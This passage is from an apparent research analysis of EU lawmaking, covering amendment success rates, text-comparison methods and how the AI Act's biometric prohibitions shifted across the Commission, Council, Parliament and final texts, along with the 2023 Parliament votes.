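| Modified | 2% | 0% |
| Not adopted | 54% | 54% |

Negotiators rejected just over half of the amendments to each directive. Häge and Kaeding conclude that Parliament did better in the informal deal, but this depends on what counts as success. The success rate was 33% for driving licences and 24% for driving time if only fully or largely adopted amendments count, and 44% and 46% if partly adopted ones count too.

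The difference is clearer for amendments to the articles, the binding part of a law. Negotiators fully or largely adopted 36% of these in the driving licence directive and 18% in the driving-time directive. But five of the six amendments to the driving-time directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, were at least partly successful. Negotiators may concede a recital when they are unwilling to change an article. A forecast about a prohibition should therefore use the lower success rate for articles.

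Häge and Kaeding attribute Parliament's advantage in early talks to the Council's shortage of staff and time. The same few deputy ambassadors handle conciliation and prepare ministers' meetings in six policy areas, while Parliament divides its work among 20 committees, so the Council has more reason to make concessions to avoid a long procedure. Two directives are too few to establish this, and the Council may simply have cared more about driving time. The driving-time case shows that an early refusal need not be final. The Council rejected 32 of 38 amendments outright at first reading, but only 15 of the 36 that Parliament put forward at second reading.

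Political scientists studied 16,939 amendments to 350 proposals from 1999 to 2009. They scored an amendment 1 if the Council accepted it in full, and 0.75 or 0.5 if the Council accepted it only in part or in principle. The average success rate was 44% in readings that did not end with the Council accepting Parliament's text. Including the readings that did raises the average to 64%, because they count as 100% by definition.

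The 44% figure excludes laws passed through informal early deals, because in those cases Parliament votes for amendments that its negotiators have already agreed with the Council. This removed 8.5% of the cases from the 1999 to 2004 term and 54% from the next one. Almost every law now passes through such a deal, so the 44% describes a procedure that has nearly disappeared. Calculating an equivalent figure for today's laws would require comparing Parliament's mandate, adopted before the trilogues, with the final text.

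Franchino and Mariotto (2012), in *Explaining negotiations in the conciliation committee*, studied the laws on which Parliament and the Council disagreed for longest. They used Wordfish, a program that places texts on a line according to how often each word appears. It assumes that

expected count of a word = exp(document effect + word effect + word weight × document position)

The document effect accounts for a text's length, and the word effect for how common the word is overall. The weight measures how strongly the word separates texts at opposite ends of the line. The program chooses the values that best match the actual word counts. Franchino and Mariotto then check whether the final text is closer to Parliament's position or the Council's.

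The final text was closer to Parliament's draft in 54 of 179 cases, or 30%. Parliament did best between 1999 and 2004, when this happened in 33 of 86 cases. But König and colleagues had earlier found that conciliation favoured Parliament from 1999 to 2002, so the result depends on the method as well as the period.

Franchino and Mariotto attribute the Council's advantage to who sits on the conciliation committee. Every government has a seat, whereas Parliament sends a delegation that can present its colleagues with a finished text to accept or reject. Unlike that delegation, the governments' negotiators can say they have no room to move. This explanation does not apply to trilogues, where the presidency negotiates alone for the Council.

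Researchers also found that the final text was often far from both starting positions. In the 1990s, most final texts were further from both Parliament's position and the Council's than those positions were from each other. That share later fell to 30% or less. Even so, a bargaining model that always predicts an outcome between the two positions would have been badly wrong about the laws in that group, provided that the dispute can be represented as positions on a single line.

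Based on these studies, a forecaster could reasonably start by giving a contested Parliament amendment to an article about a one in four chance of surviving more or less as written, and a little under a one in two chance of surviving in some form. Both figures are based mainly on laws from before 2010.

### What raises the success rate

Commission support is the most consistent predictor of whether Parliament's amendments reach the final law. Kirpsza found that Parliament's demands succeeded more often when the Commission backed them, and Franchino and Mariotto found the same for conciliation. One reason is that if the Commission takes an amendment into its own proposal, the Council can remove it only by unanimity. The Commission can also argue for an amendment in the Council's working parties, where its officials attend every meeting. In the two transport directives, the Commission fully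 supported 54% of Parliament's amendments on driving licences and 40% of those on driving time. Negotiators also adopted a larger share of the driving licence amendments in full. A forecaster can often use this predictor because the Commission's view is often available before the trilogues end.

Evidence about rapporteurs is less consistent. In Franchino and Mariotto's estimates, having a rapporteur from one of the two largest groups raised the probability that Parliament won in conciliation by 13 to 15 percentage points. In the study of 16,939 amendments, the corresponding gain in the success rate was 6.5 points in the 1999 to 2004 term and 8 points in the next. But Laloux and Delreux found that laws deviated from the mandate about as much under rapporteurs from large groups as under those from small ones. The laws they studied are more recent and all went through informal talks, so they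 are closer to present practice.

Ideological distance also mattered in the study of 16,939 amendments. In the earlier term, Parliament did worse when the rapporteur was far from the Council's median on European integration. In the later term, it did worse when the responsible committee was far from the Council's median on the left-right scale. The researchers think committees had begun to supervise their rapporteurs more closely. Some apparent advantages were associated with less success, including a rapporteur's professional experience in the field in the earlier term and long service in Parliament in the later one. The researchers suspect experienced negotiators were overambitious.

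Each additional amendment lowered the expected success rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or about ten points per hundred amendments. This is another reason to expect a low rate on a bill as heavily amended as the AI Act, although the estimate comes from laws with far fewer amendments and may not hold at that scale.

Kirpsza tested nine conditions and found support for seven. Besides unity and the Commission's backing, Parliament did better when

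- it linked several bills in one package,
- it negotiated in trilogues,
- the talks took place near the end of a parliamentary term,
- the rapporteur came from the country holding the Council presidency, or
- the presidency was busy with many other bills.

The finding on packages is consistent with the exchange model, in which actors give way on one issue to win on another. The finding on the end of a term needs care because Kirpsza counted a law as end-of-term only if it was both proposed and adopted within the last 20 months of the term. The AI Act took just over three years from proposal to adoption, so it would not qualify even though negotiators reached the deal six months before an election.

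Several of these conditions are known early. The rapporteur's group and nationality are known from the start, and the presidency calendar is fixed years ahead. But forecasters usually want to predict the fate of a single amendment, and these conditions shift the odds for all the amendments to a bill without identifying which of Parliament's demands will fail.

### Laws on policing, borders and justice

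The closest precedents for rules on how the police may use biometric systems are in what the EU calls justice and home affairs, which covers policing, criminal law, asylum and borders. Tacea (2021), in *A New Research Agenda*, collected 529 legislative procedures in this field, proposed between January 1998 and December 2017. For each, she compared the main drafts with the final law article by article and calculated their similarity, from 0% (completely different) to 100% (identical). She used the act that the institutions' presidents signed as the final version, because lawyers and linguists sometimes change the text substantially before the Official Journal publishes it.

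The table shows the average similarity to the final law under three sets of rules. The Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in December 2009, confirmed Parliament as an equal lawmaker in most of this field.

| Draft | Consultation (248 procedures) | Joint lawmaking before Lisbon (61) | Joint lawmaking after Lisbon (110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 87.8% | 84.6% | 92.7% |
| Parliament's committee report | 87.4% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
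| Text adopted in plenary | 88.6% | 86.9% | 99.7% |
| Council's position | – | 77.5% (19 procedures) | 94.1% |

After Lisbon, the committee's report was on average the closest to the final law of the three drafts available before a deal. Its lead over the Council's position is less than two points, however, and all the scores are high because most of the text is undisputed. The plenary's 99.7% is not a forecast, because the plenary is normally voting on the deal itself when it adopts its position.

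High similarity also does not show that Parliament had influence. Under consultation, the Council was free to disregard Parliament, yet Parliament's text was as similar to the final law as the Commission's. The higher scores after Lisbon may mean that Parliament won more often, or that it asked for less. Tacea interprets them as a sign that both Parliament and the Commission became more pragmatic. Case studies in this field also found that Parliament tended to compromise with the Council, even against its own preferences.

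Some of the published figures must be inaccurate. Tacea reports that scores for the plenary texts after Lisbon range from 99.7% to 100% with a standard deviation of 1.16, which is impossible for such a narrow range. The small differences between the drafts are therefore weak evidence for preferring one over another.

Her article-level comparisons are more informative, because overall scores can hide large differences between articles. On a law giving temporary protection to large groups of displaced people, the Commission's proposal and Parliament's text were both about 86% similar to the final version overall. In Article 13, on family reunification, the Commission's text scored 86% and Parliament's only 53%, because the Council ignored Parliament's attempt to strengthen the right. In Article 18, on asylum seekers, the Council adopted some of Parliament's changes, and Parliament's text scored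 86% against the Commission's 59%.

In the same example, the Commission's version of Article 13 scored 86% even though it was nearly three times as long as the adopted version, according to the lengths in the dataset. Unless those lengths are wrong, the index seems to give little weight to deletions, which can be the most important changes in a law that lists prohibitions.

Tacea also describes a law she picked at random, on fraud with cards and other non-cash payments. The three institutions started with texts that differed considerably from the final law and agreed only in the third and last trilogue. One article of the final law resembled the Council's position and the next one Parliament's, so a rule that always favoured either of them would have been wrong on one article.

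### When a few words decide the meaning

The weakness of all these word counts is that they treat every edit alike. Laloux acknowledges this limitation of the method. Its consequences are easy to see in an invented prohibition:

*Police forces shall not use facial recognition in public places.*

Suppose that negotiators add "unless a judge has authorised the search" to a ban on police use of a technology. The addition counts as seven edits, so in a mandate of 10,000 words it would raise the deviation score by at most 0.0007, which is negligible next to the average of 0.40. But the police could use the technology whenever a judge agreed, and a forecast that the law would contain a ban without exceptions would be wrong.

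Now suppose that they reword the original sentence instead:

*The use of facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces by law enforcement authorities shall be prohibited.*

This rewrite takes 15 edits, more than twice as many, but leaves the rule nearly the same. Judged by edit count, it would be the larger change.

Changes to numbers cause the same problem. In the earlier record-keeping example for the bargaining models, replacing "24 months" with "6 months" is a single edit, but it moves the outcome from Parliament's position to the Council's.

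Laloux and Delreux remove very common words before comparing texts, and several widely used English lists of such words include "not". With one of those lists, "shall not use" and "shall use" become identical, so a reversal would count as no change. Whether this affected their scores depends on the list they used. It would hardly affect an average over 111 laws, but it could hide the only change a forecaster cares about.

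Studies of many laws also show that the amount of editing can differ from the change in content. Pierce (2023), in *Trilogues in EU Legislation*, measured changes to bills by edit distance and by position on a Wordfish scale. Bills that went through trilogues had neither more nor fewer edits than others, but their position shifted less. Disagreement between the main actors was associated with fewer edits but larger shifts in position. On a bitterly contested bill, a small number of edits might therefore reflect hard bargaining over a few passages, and a forecaster should not take it as evidence that little changed.

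Following amendments one by one avoids part of the problem, because a person reads each amendment. That person still has to decide how to code a ban that has gained an exception. If Parliament proposes the prohibition above and the final law contains it with the "unless" clause, one researcher might record the amendment as largely adopted, since all ten of its words survived. Another might call it partly adopted or a failure. In Häge and Kaeding's figures, moving the line between success and failure by one category reversed which directive had the higher success rate.

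Kirpsza's approach is closer to what a forecaster needs. He grouped all changes on the same issue into one demand, ignored demands that the Council did not contest, and recorded whether the final law met each remaining demand. To apply this approach to a prohibition, a forecaster would still have to decide in advance whether a ban with exceptions meets the demand. This requires reading each version of the article and noting what it forbids, whom it binds and which exceptions it allows.

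## The biometric prohibitions in four texts

The AI Act's biometric rules changed across four public texts: the Commission's proposal of April 2021, the Council's general approach of December 2022, Parliament's mandate of June 2023 and the Act adopted in 2024. In each, Article 5 lists prohibited practices and Annex III lists high-risk uses. Companies may sell a high-risk system, and others may use it, if they meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Moving a practice from Article 5 to Annex III therefore replaces a ban with these requirements.

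The European Parliament printed its amendments next to the Commission's wording, so one document contains both. The general approach is in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), and the final text is in the version that Parliament and the Council prepared for signature in May 2024. The table covers five practices, starting with the real-time identification of passers-by. After-the-fact identification runs the same matching on recorded material. Biometric categorisation uses bodily data to sort people into groups, such as religions. Scraping is the automatic collection of images, and emotion recognition uses bodily data to infer feelings or intentions.

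| Practice | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification in public places | Prohibited for law enforcement, with three exceptions | Same prohibition, wider exceptions | Prohibited for everyone, no exceptions | Prohibited for law enforcement, with three rewritten exceptions |
| After-the-fact identification | High-risk | High-risk | Prohibited, except for police searches linked to a serious past crime, with judicial authorisation | High-risk; police need authorisation for most searches for a suspect |
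| Biometric categorisation | Duty to inform people | Duty to inform people | Prohibited for sensitive or protected traits, except in approved therapy | Prohibited for a closed list of traits, with an exemption for police |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images | No specific rule | No specific rule | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk for police and border authorities; duty to inform people elsewhere | Same | Prohibited in policing, border management, work and education | Prohibited at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |

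### Real-time identification in public places

The Commission proposed to prohibit real-time biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, unless it was strictly necessary for one of three objectives. The Council kept this structure. Parliament deleted the exceptions, their conditions and the reference to law enforcement, which left a clause forbidding anyone to use real-time biometric identification in public places. Its plenary also rejected an amendment that could have allowed police use in exceptional cases, according to Euronews (2023). The negotiators then returned to the Commission's structure and rewrote all three exceptions.

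The exception for victims originally covered targeted searches for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children. The final version names three crimes (abduction, human trafficking and sexual exploitation) and adds missing persons of any age. It therefore excludes, for example, robbery victims, but lets police search for missing people without any sign of a crime. This broadening may be smaller than it looks, because the European Commission had already told an expert group that it read its own proposal as covering missing persons where police could not rule out a crime.

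The Commission's exception for threats required a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to life or physical safety, or a threat of a terrorist attack. The Council dropped "imminent" and added threats to health and to critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The negotiators restored the Commission's wording on life and physical safety and left out the Council's additions. For terrorism, they required a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat, so an attack need not be imminent. This phrase was in none of the three drafts' lists of exceptions, but it was familiar to lawyers in the field. The EU's Court of Justice had used almost the same words in a 2020 ruling on the bulk storage of communications data.

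The exception for suspects depends on the crime and the maximum sentence it carries. The Commission used the 32 categories of offence in the European arrest warrant law, under which EU countries hand over suspects to one another, and required a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned. The Council added other specific offences with a maximum of at least five years and replaced "perpetrator or suspect" with "natural person", which could include a witness. The negotiators narrowed the exception in the adopted article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5*. The person must be a suspect, the maximum sentence must be at least four years, and the offence must be in Annex II, a new list of 16 offences that includes terrorism, murder, rape and armed robbery.

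Police looking for a murder suspect could use real-time identification under the Commission's, the Council's and the final text. For fraud with a maximum sentence of five years, the Commission's and Council's texts would have allowed it, but the final Act does not because fraud is not in Annex II. For burglary with a maximum sentence of eight years, only the Council's text would have allowed it.

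The three texts that allow exceptions all require a judge or an independent administrative authority to authorise each use in advance, but let police start without permission in an emergency. The Commission would have let police ask during or after the use, with no deadline. The Council required them to ask while the system was running and to stop at once if the authority refused. The final Act gives them at most 24 hours to ask. Recital 35, reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX (2024), states that after a refusal police should also delete the data and results, and that no decision with adverse legal effects should be based solely on a match.

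The Act also allows police to use a system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. They must first assess its impact on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, though in an emergency they can register it later. They must also notify two national supervisory authorities of each use. The impact assessment comes from Parliament's mandate, which required one for high-risk systems generally.

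Under the Commission's, the Council's and the final text, the exceptions also apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing police to use them. The prohibition is therefore complete in any country without such a law. The final Act lets countries set stricter rules than its own.

The final Act departs furthest from Parliament's mandate in its treatment of private users. Parliament's ban would have applied to private as well as public bodies, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out in 2023. A supermarket that matched customers' faces to a list of known shoplifters would have broken it. The final prohibition does not apply to the supermarket unless it is acting for law enforcement. However, the GDPR generally forbids using biometric data to identify people without a ground such as explicit consent, and Article 5 of the Act leaves that rule in place. A forecaster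 would therefore have needed to predict whether the AI Act would prohibit a practice separately from whether the practice would be legal.

The final wording is closest to the Commission's, but its suspect exception follows the Council in part, allowing police to use the systems for "localisation or identification" and omitting the Commission's "detection". None of Parliament's blanket clause remains. The main new elements are the 16-offence list, the four-year minimum, the 24-hour limit, the wording on terrorism and the restriction to confirming a targeted person's identity. A forecaster who chose among the three drafts would have been wrong on each of these.

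### After-the-fact identification

The Commission and the Council both listed remote biometric identification as high-risk, whether live or on recordings, and neither required police to get authorisation for each search of recorded material. Parliament moved the analysis of recorded footage of public places to the prohibitions in Article 5. It allowed an exception only for law enforcement, with judicial authorisation, when the analysis was strictly necessary for a targeted search connected to a specific serious crime that had already taken place.

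Parliament's mandate would have let police run facial recognition on recordings only with judicial approval and in connection with a serious crime. Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, described these conditions as alternatives, but Parliament joined them with "and". It also defined serious crime narrowly, by reference to an article of the EU treaties that covers crimes with a cross-border dimension, such as terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime. An ordinary murder is not on that list, so police could not have run facial recognition on recordings from the street where one had happened. This made the mandate unusually strict, and in one respect stricter than the exceptions the Commission had proposed for live identification.

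The negotiators moved the practice back to the high-risk list and added a duty for the police in Article 26, which Springlex (2024) reproduces. When police use such a system for a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They can request it from a court, or from an administrative body whose decisions are binding and open to review by a court. If the request is refused, the police must stop using the system for that search and delete the personal data linked to it.

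Article 26 does not set a minimum sentence or list offences, so the crime can be minor. It also exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect from authorisation, if the search is based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a shop's camera recorded a theft, police could probably compare the thief's face with a database of photographs without authorisation. They would need authorisation to then search a month of recordings from the city's cameras for the man they had identified. Parliament's mandate would not have allowed either search for a theft.

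The Act also forbids police to use these systems in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of a crime or a specific missing person. Recital 95, in the text reproduced by DATUREX, adds that use should be limited in place and time and should draw on a closed set of legally acquired footage. A recital helps courts interpret an article but does not create a separate obligation.

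The final Act is therefore closest to the Commission and Council texts in treating the practice as high-risk and legal. Its conditions are closer to Parliament's amendment, which also contains the authorisation requirement and the phrase "targeted search". The 48-hour limit and the exemption for initial identification were new.

The change of category later affected when the rules applied. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes an amending law that postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, whereas the prohibitions have applied since February 2025.

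The distinction between real-time and after-the-fact identification matters more in the final Act than in Parliament's mandate, which severely restricted both. The Commission defined real-time identification as identification without significant delay and included "limited short delays", so that police could not avoid the prohibition by waiting briefly. The Council narrowed the definition to instantaneous or near-instantaneous identification. Parliament removed "short", which would have brought longer delays under the ban. The negotiators restored the Commission's wording, but the Act does not specify how many minutes or hours count as a short delay.

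### Biometric categorisation

The Commission did not propose to prohibit biometric categorisation, but it required those who used such a system to inform the people exposed to it. Systems permitted by law for detecting crime were exempt from that duty. The definition gave sex, age, hair colour, eye colour, tattoos, ethnic origin, and sexual or political orientation as examples. The Council removed these examples but kept the Commission's approach.

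According to the IAPP's comparison, the Commission treated categorisation as high-risk and the Council removed it from the list. The heading in the Commission's Annex III mentioned categorisation, but the only use listed under it was remote identification, so the Council probably removed nothing of substance.

Parliament prohibited systems that categorise people by "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics" or by inferences about those attributes. The accompanying recital listed gender, gender identity, race, ethnic origin, migration or citizenship status, political and sexual orientation, religion, disability, and any other ground on which EU law prohibits discrimination. The only exception was for approved therapeutic purposes with the informed consent of the people concerned.

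The negotiators kept a prohibition but replaced this open category with a closed list. The article, as reproduced by the consultancy Prighter, covers systems that sort individuals by inferring their race, religion or philosophical belief, political opinions, sex life, sexual orientation or trade union membership. These traits come largely from the GDPR's list of specially protected data. The negotiators dropped gender, disability, and migration or citizenship status. They also dropped ethnic origin as a separate term, although a court might read "race" as including it. Parliament's recital did not list trade union membership among its examples, but its reference to the GDPR would have covered it.

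The exemptions were new too. The prohibition does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for example to check that a set of training images includes enough people from each ethnic group. It also does not cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read literally, this could let police sort faces by presumed religion. Recital 30 of the Act suggests a narrower meaning, because its example is sorting images by hair or eye colour, which police might do when looking for a suspect. A court could adopt either reading, so it is unclear how much of the ban applies to police.

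For private companies, the final wording is closest to Parliament's, because only Parliament had proposed a prohibition. For police, it is closer to the Commission's and the Council's, which allowed the practice. The phrase "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics" survived in Annex III, where it defines the categorisation systems that are high-risk. A program that traced the origin of the Act's words would attribute that phrase to Parliament, although the negotiators had moved it from a prohibition to a list of permitted uses.

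### Untargeted scraping of facial images

Neither the Commission nor the Council mentioned scraping in Article 5. Parliament prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". The best-known example is Clearview AI, a US company that collected billions of photographs from websites and sold police forces access to its search tool.

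The final prohibition repeats Parliament's definition of the practice word for word, with no exception, even for police. The negotiators added only a few words of legal drafting, so that the Act prohibits putting a system into service "for this specific purpose". A forecast that Parliament's text would survive was almost exactly right for only this one of the five practices.

The ban changed less in practice than it might seem, because the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France had each already fined Clearview €20 million under the GDPR in 2022. In the bargaining models' terms, the reference point was already close to Parliament's position, so the Council had little to lose by agreeing.

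The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind courts, explain that the ban does not apply to biometric data other than faces, such as voice samples, or to a search for images of one particular person. It also does not stop a company from collecting faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people, because the resulting database is not for recognising anyone.

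### Emotion recognition

The Commission and the Council listed as high-risk any system that police or border authorities use as a lie detector or to detect a person's emotional state. For other uses, both texts required that people be told the system was operating. Parliament prohibited systems that infer people's emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education institutions.

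The negotiators kept Parliament's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions but dropped it for law enforcement and border management. They also added an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. A system that infers whether a call-centre employee is angry is therefore illegal, while a similar system used by police in an interview is legal but classed as high-risk. Police may not have to tell the person, because the Act's duty to inform exempts systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime.

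The Act's reasons for the ban do not fit this distinction well. Recital 44 cites serious doubts about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, including its limited reliability, and the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and pupils. Both concerns apply at least as strongly to a suspect in a police station or an asylum seeker at a border. This does not make the result arbitrary, since police work might justify a risk that staff management does not. But a forecaster who relied on these reasons would have expected the ban to cover all four areas or none.

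The European Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions more narrowly than their wording suggests. Its guidelines limit safety reasons to the protection of life and health, so an employer cannot use the safety exception to prevent theft. General monitoring of stress at work does not qualify under either exception. According to the guidelines, the prohibition does not cover a call centre that analyses its customers' anger, because customers are not employees, or systems that infer emotions from the content of written text.

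The negotiators divided this dispute by area. The final clause is closest to Parliament's wording for the two areas it still covers, and to the Commission's and the Council's for police and borders. The only substantial new wording is the exception for medical and safety uses.

### Definitions and exclusions outside Article 5

The reach of these prohibitions also depends on clauses elsewhere in the Act, most importantly the exclusion of national security. The Commission had excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. The Council added defence and national security, whichever type of organisation carries out the activity, and the final Act contains a similar exclusion. An intelligence service could therefore use any of the five practices for national security without breaching Article 5, though national law and human rights law would still apply. Parliament's mandate had no such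 exclusion, so a forecaster who read only the article on prohibited practices would have missed one of the Council's largest gains.

The Council also stated in a recital that publicly accessible spaces do not include prisons or border control areas. The final Act has a similar recital. Police can therefore use live identification at a passport checkpoint without relying on any of the three exceptions, although the system would still be high-risk.

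The Commission's proposal copied the GDPR's definition of biometric data, which covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A camera that estimates whether a pupil is bored does not need to identify the pupil, so its developer could argue that it processed no biometric data and was therefore not an emotion recognition system. Parliament closed this gap by adding a new category, "biometric-based data", to the definitions of emotion recognition and categorisation, while the Council deleted the identification condition from the definition of biometric data.

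The negotiators dropped Parliament's new category and adopted the Council's definition word for word. By a count of the words adopted, Parliament lost, but the final wording does most of what its amendment was meant to do. Some doubt remains because, under recital 14, biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR, which still contains the condition.

Parliament's definition of emotion recognition also included thoughts and states of mind, but the final one covers only emotions and intentions, as the Commission had proposed. A recital excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue, so a system that warns when a lorry driver is falling asleep does not count as emotion recognition.

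### How much of the prohibitions is left

Before the trilogues began, Ceraulo and Reis, writing for the digital rights organisation CDT Europe, argued that the police exceptions in the Council's general approach would dilute the ban on untargeted facial recognition until the ban became the exception. They objected to the additions on infrastructure and health, to the extension to all offences with a five-year sentence, and to the exclusion of border areas. The negotiators removed the first two and kept the third. On live identification by police, the final Act is therefore clearly stricter than the general approach, though far weaker than the text Ceraulo and Reis supported.

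An earlier CDT Europe analysis (2023) found it unclear whether the Commission meant to prohibit all live identification or only untargeted use, and thought that the general approach tended to confirm the second reading. If the aim was only to stop police from identifying everyone who walks past, the law was never meant to forbid searching for one named suspect. The final requirement to target a specific person supports this reading. However, a camera looking for one suspect has to scan everyone else's face too. People who object to the scanning itself will therefore see little difference between targeted and untargeted use, though the difference will matter a lot to those who object to police keeping a record of who was where.

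Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* reports criticism of the final text's safeguards by Douwe Korff, a professor of international law at London Metropolitan University. He argues that systems developed and tested in regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) need neither a fundamental rights assessment nor registration, which he thinks could create a loophole for police to use them in an emergency. He also criticises the duty to notify the supervisory authorities. The Act sets no deadline for notifications and excludes sensitive operational data from them, so an authority may learn late, and in little detail, that police have used a system.

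The sandbox argument depends on police being able to present a real operation as a test. That is harder to do outside sandboxes, because the Act's rules on real-world testing there apply without prejudice to Article 5. Korff's point about notification is stronger because it concerns how the ordinary procedure works and does not require anyone to abuse it.

Defenders of the exceptions argue that a complete ban would prevent police from using an effective tool when it matters most. The Council's recitals describe the permitted uses as narrowly defined situations in which a substantial public interest outweighs the risks. The Commission's presentation gave examples, including finding trafficking victims and vulnerable missing people who urgently need medication. *Remote Biometric Identification*, an article on the AI Act and law enforcement written during the negotiations, concludes that the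 Commission and the Council struck a balance between policing and fundamental rights, while Parliament's approach was problematic for law enforcement.

The defenders' case relies on the safeguards working together. The Commission described a system in which police could activate identification only for a listed objective and with approval from a judge or independent authority, and two experts had to confirm each match. The final Act keeps the two-person check as a general rule, but national or EU law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The case is therefore strong for a country that passes a narrow law and applies every safeguard, but weaker for one that uses every permitted derogation.

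Neither side can yet point to court rulings or enforcement decisions on the final wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported, about a year after the prohibitions began to apply, that no authority had announced enforcement action under them. It also found that enforcement was divided among many national authorities, which could lead countries to interpret the police exemptions differently.

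## What the 2023 votes signalled and how the biometric deal was made

On 14 June 2023, Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a mandate that banned live biometric identification in public places outright. These totals were a poor guide to how firmly Parliament would defend the ban, because members had also voted on the ban separately, by much narrower margins. Several governments had also already said that they would not accept it.

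### The committee vote of 11 May

The two lead committees approved the draft mandate by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release. Parliament's official *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists the names of 83 members in favour.

On that list, 26 of the 29 EPP members who took part voted for the mandate. Yet earlier that day the committees had rejected, in a separate vote, an EPP amendment to allow live identification by police, according to *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying*, a report by Agence Europe, a news agency that covers the EU. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who wanted a strict ban, gave a result of 57 to 36 with 10 abstentions, but Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote*, which quotes him, does not make clear which vote he meant. His figures add up to 103, the same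 total as in the press release for the final vote, so he was probably counting the separate vote on biometric identification.

If so, at least 17 of the 36 members on the losing side later voted for the mandate, because only 19 members opposed it or abstained. The votes against are also a poor measure of opposition to the ban on live identification, because four of the seven came from the Left group, which supported the ban and must have objected to something else.

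### The plenary vote of 14 June

The EPP then tabled amendments for the plenary that would have restored police exceptions close to the Commission's, for searching for missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and finding suspects of serious crimes. Agence Europe reported that other groups were surprised because the EPP had already obtained a concession. Under that concession, the mandate let police use after-the-fact identification with a court's permission.

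Accounts differ on whether the EPP broke an agreement. Brando Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs, said it had, telling reporters that it was "better to respect pacts". The IAPP, citing the news site Euractiv, reported that the agreement among the four main groups had fallen apart, but that the EPP had been allowed some flexibility to table new amendments. Volpicelli (2023) wrote in Politico that the EPP filed its amendments over the objections of its own members in charge of the bill.

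The plenary rejected the EPP's amendments. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, report 335 votes for the ban and 235 against. The plenary also rejected an EPP recital stating that the benefits of live identification could outweigh its risks in extraordinary circumstances.

| Vote in 2023 | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
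| 11 May, committees: probably the separate vote on biometric identification | 57 | 36 | 10 |
| 11 May, committees: whole draft mandate | 84 | 7 | 12 |
| 14 June, plenary: ban on live identification without police exceptions | 335 | 235 | not reported |
| 14 June, plenary: EPP recital in favour of exceptions | 233 | 327 | not reported |
| 14 June, plenary: additional ban on automated behavioural surveillance | 277 | 306 | 38 |
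| 14 June, plenary: whole mandate | 499 | 28 | 93 |

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups that had lobbied for the bans, described the margins on the biometric clauses as "neither a knife-edge, nor a landslide". Its *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) gives a range of 38 to 94 votes. The upper figure matches the vote on the recital, but the 335 to 235 vote has a margin of 100, so at least one of the two accounts is slightly wrong. At the 38-vote margin, 20 members changing sides would have reversed the result.

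The EPP voted against the Socialists, the liberal Renew Europe, the Greens and the Left on this question. It had fewer than 180 seats, so dozens of members from other groups must have voted for exceptions as well.

The plenary also rejected an attempt to extend the committees' bans, shown in the fifth row of the table. Greens and others wanted to ban software that flags unusual behaviour in public, which France was planning to use at the 2024 Olympics. The amendment failed by 29 votes according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023), or by 27 according to EDRi. The plenary adopted the committees' text word for word as its mandate, so a forecaster who had assumed in May that it would follow the committees would have been right.

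### How a large majority can hide a narrow one

In the final vote, members choose between the whole text and no mandate. A member who lost on one article but likes most of the others will normally vote in favour, particularly if their group has won concessions elsewhere. The final total therefore measures support for having a law along these lines and is little guide to support for any single clause.

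In June, 499 members voted for the mandate and 121 voted against it or abstained. If all 235 members who opposed the ban took part in this final vote, at least 114 of them voted for the mandate, or 23% of those in favour. The true number was probably higher, since Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* quotes Benifei as saying after the vote that a very large majority of the EPP had supported the report.

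Both rapporteurs presented a wide margin as an advantage in the negotiations. Before the vote, Dragoș Tudorache asked the chamber for "a powerful mandate", according to the verbatim record, which the European Parliament published in Danish as *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2023). Afterwards, Benifei said that the result strengthened Parliament's position against the governments. In studies of earlier laws, however, the size of the majority behind a mandate hardly predicts how far negotiators depart from it. The narrower vote on the clause was more relevant, because the Council could see that a large minority in Parliament already shared its position.

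The Council needed to convince only a minority of the ban's supporters to win approval for a law with police exceptions. With 620 members voting and none abstaining, a majority is 311. If the 235 members who opposed the ban accepted such a law, it would have needed only 76 of the ban's 335 supporters, fewer than one in four. The ban could have been saved only if nearly all its supporters were willing to vote down the whole Act.

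### What an observer could have known on 15 June

Parliament's majority for the ban was recent. Renew Europe had joined the Socialists and Greens in supporting it only in September 2022, as Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* reported at the time. Tudorache, a Renew member, had opposed the ban earlier that year.

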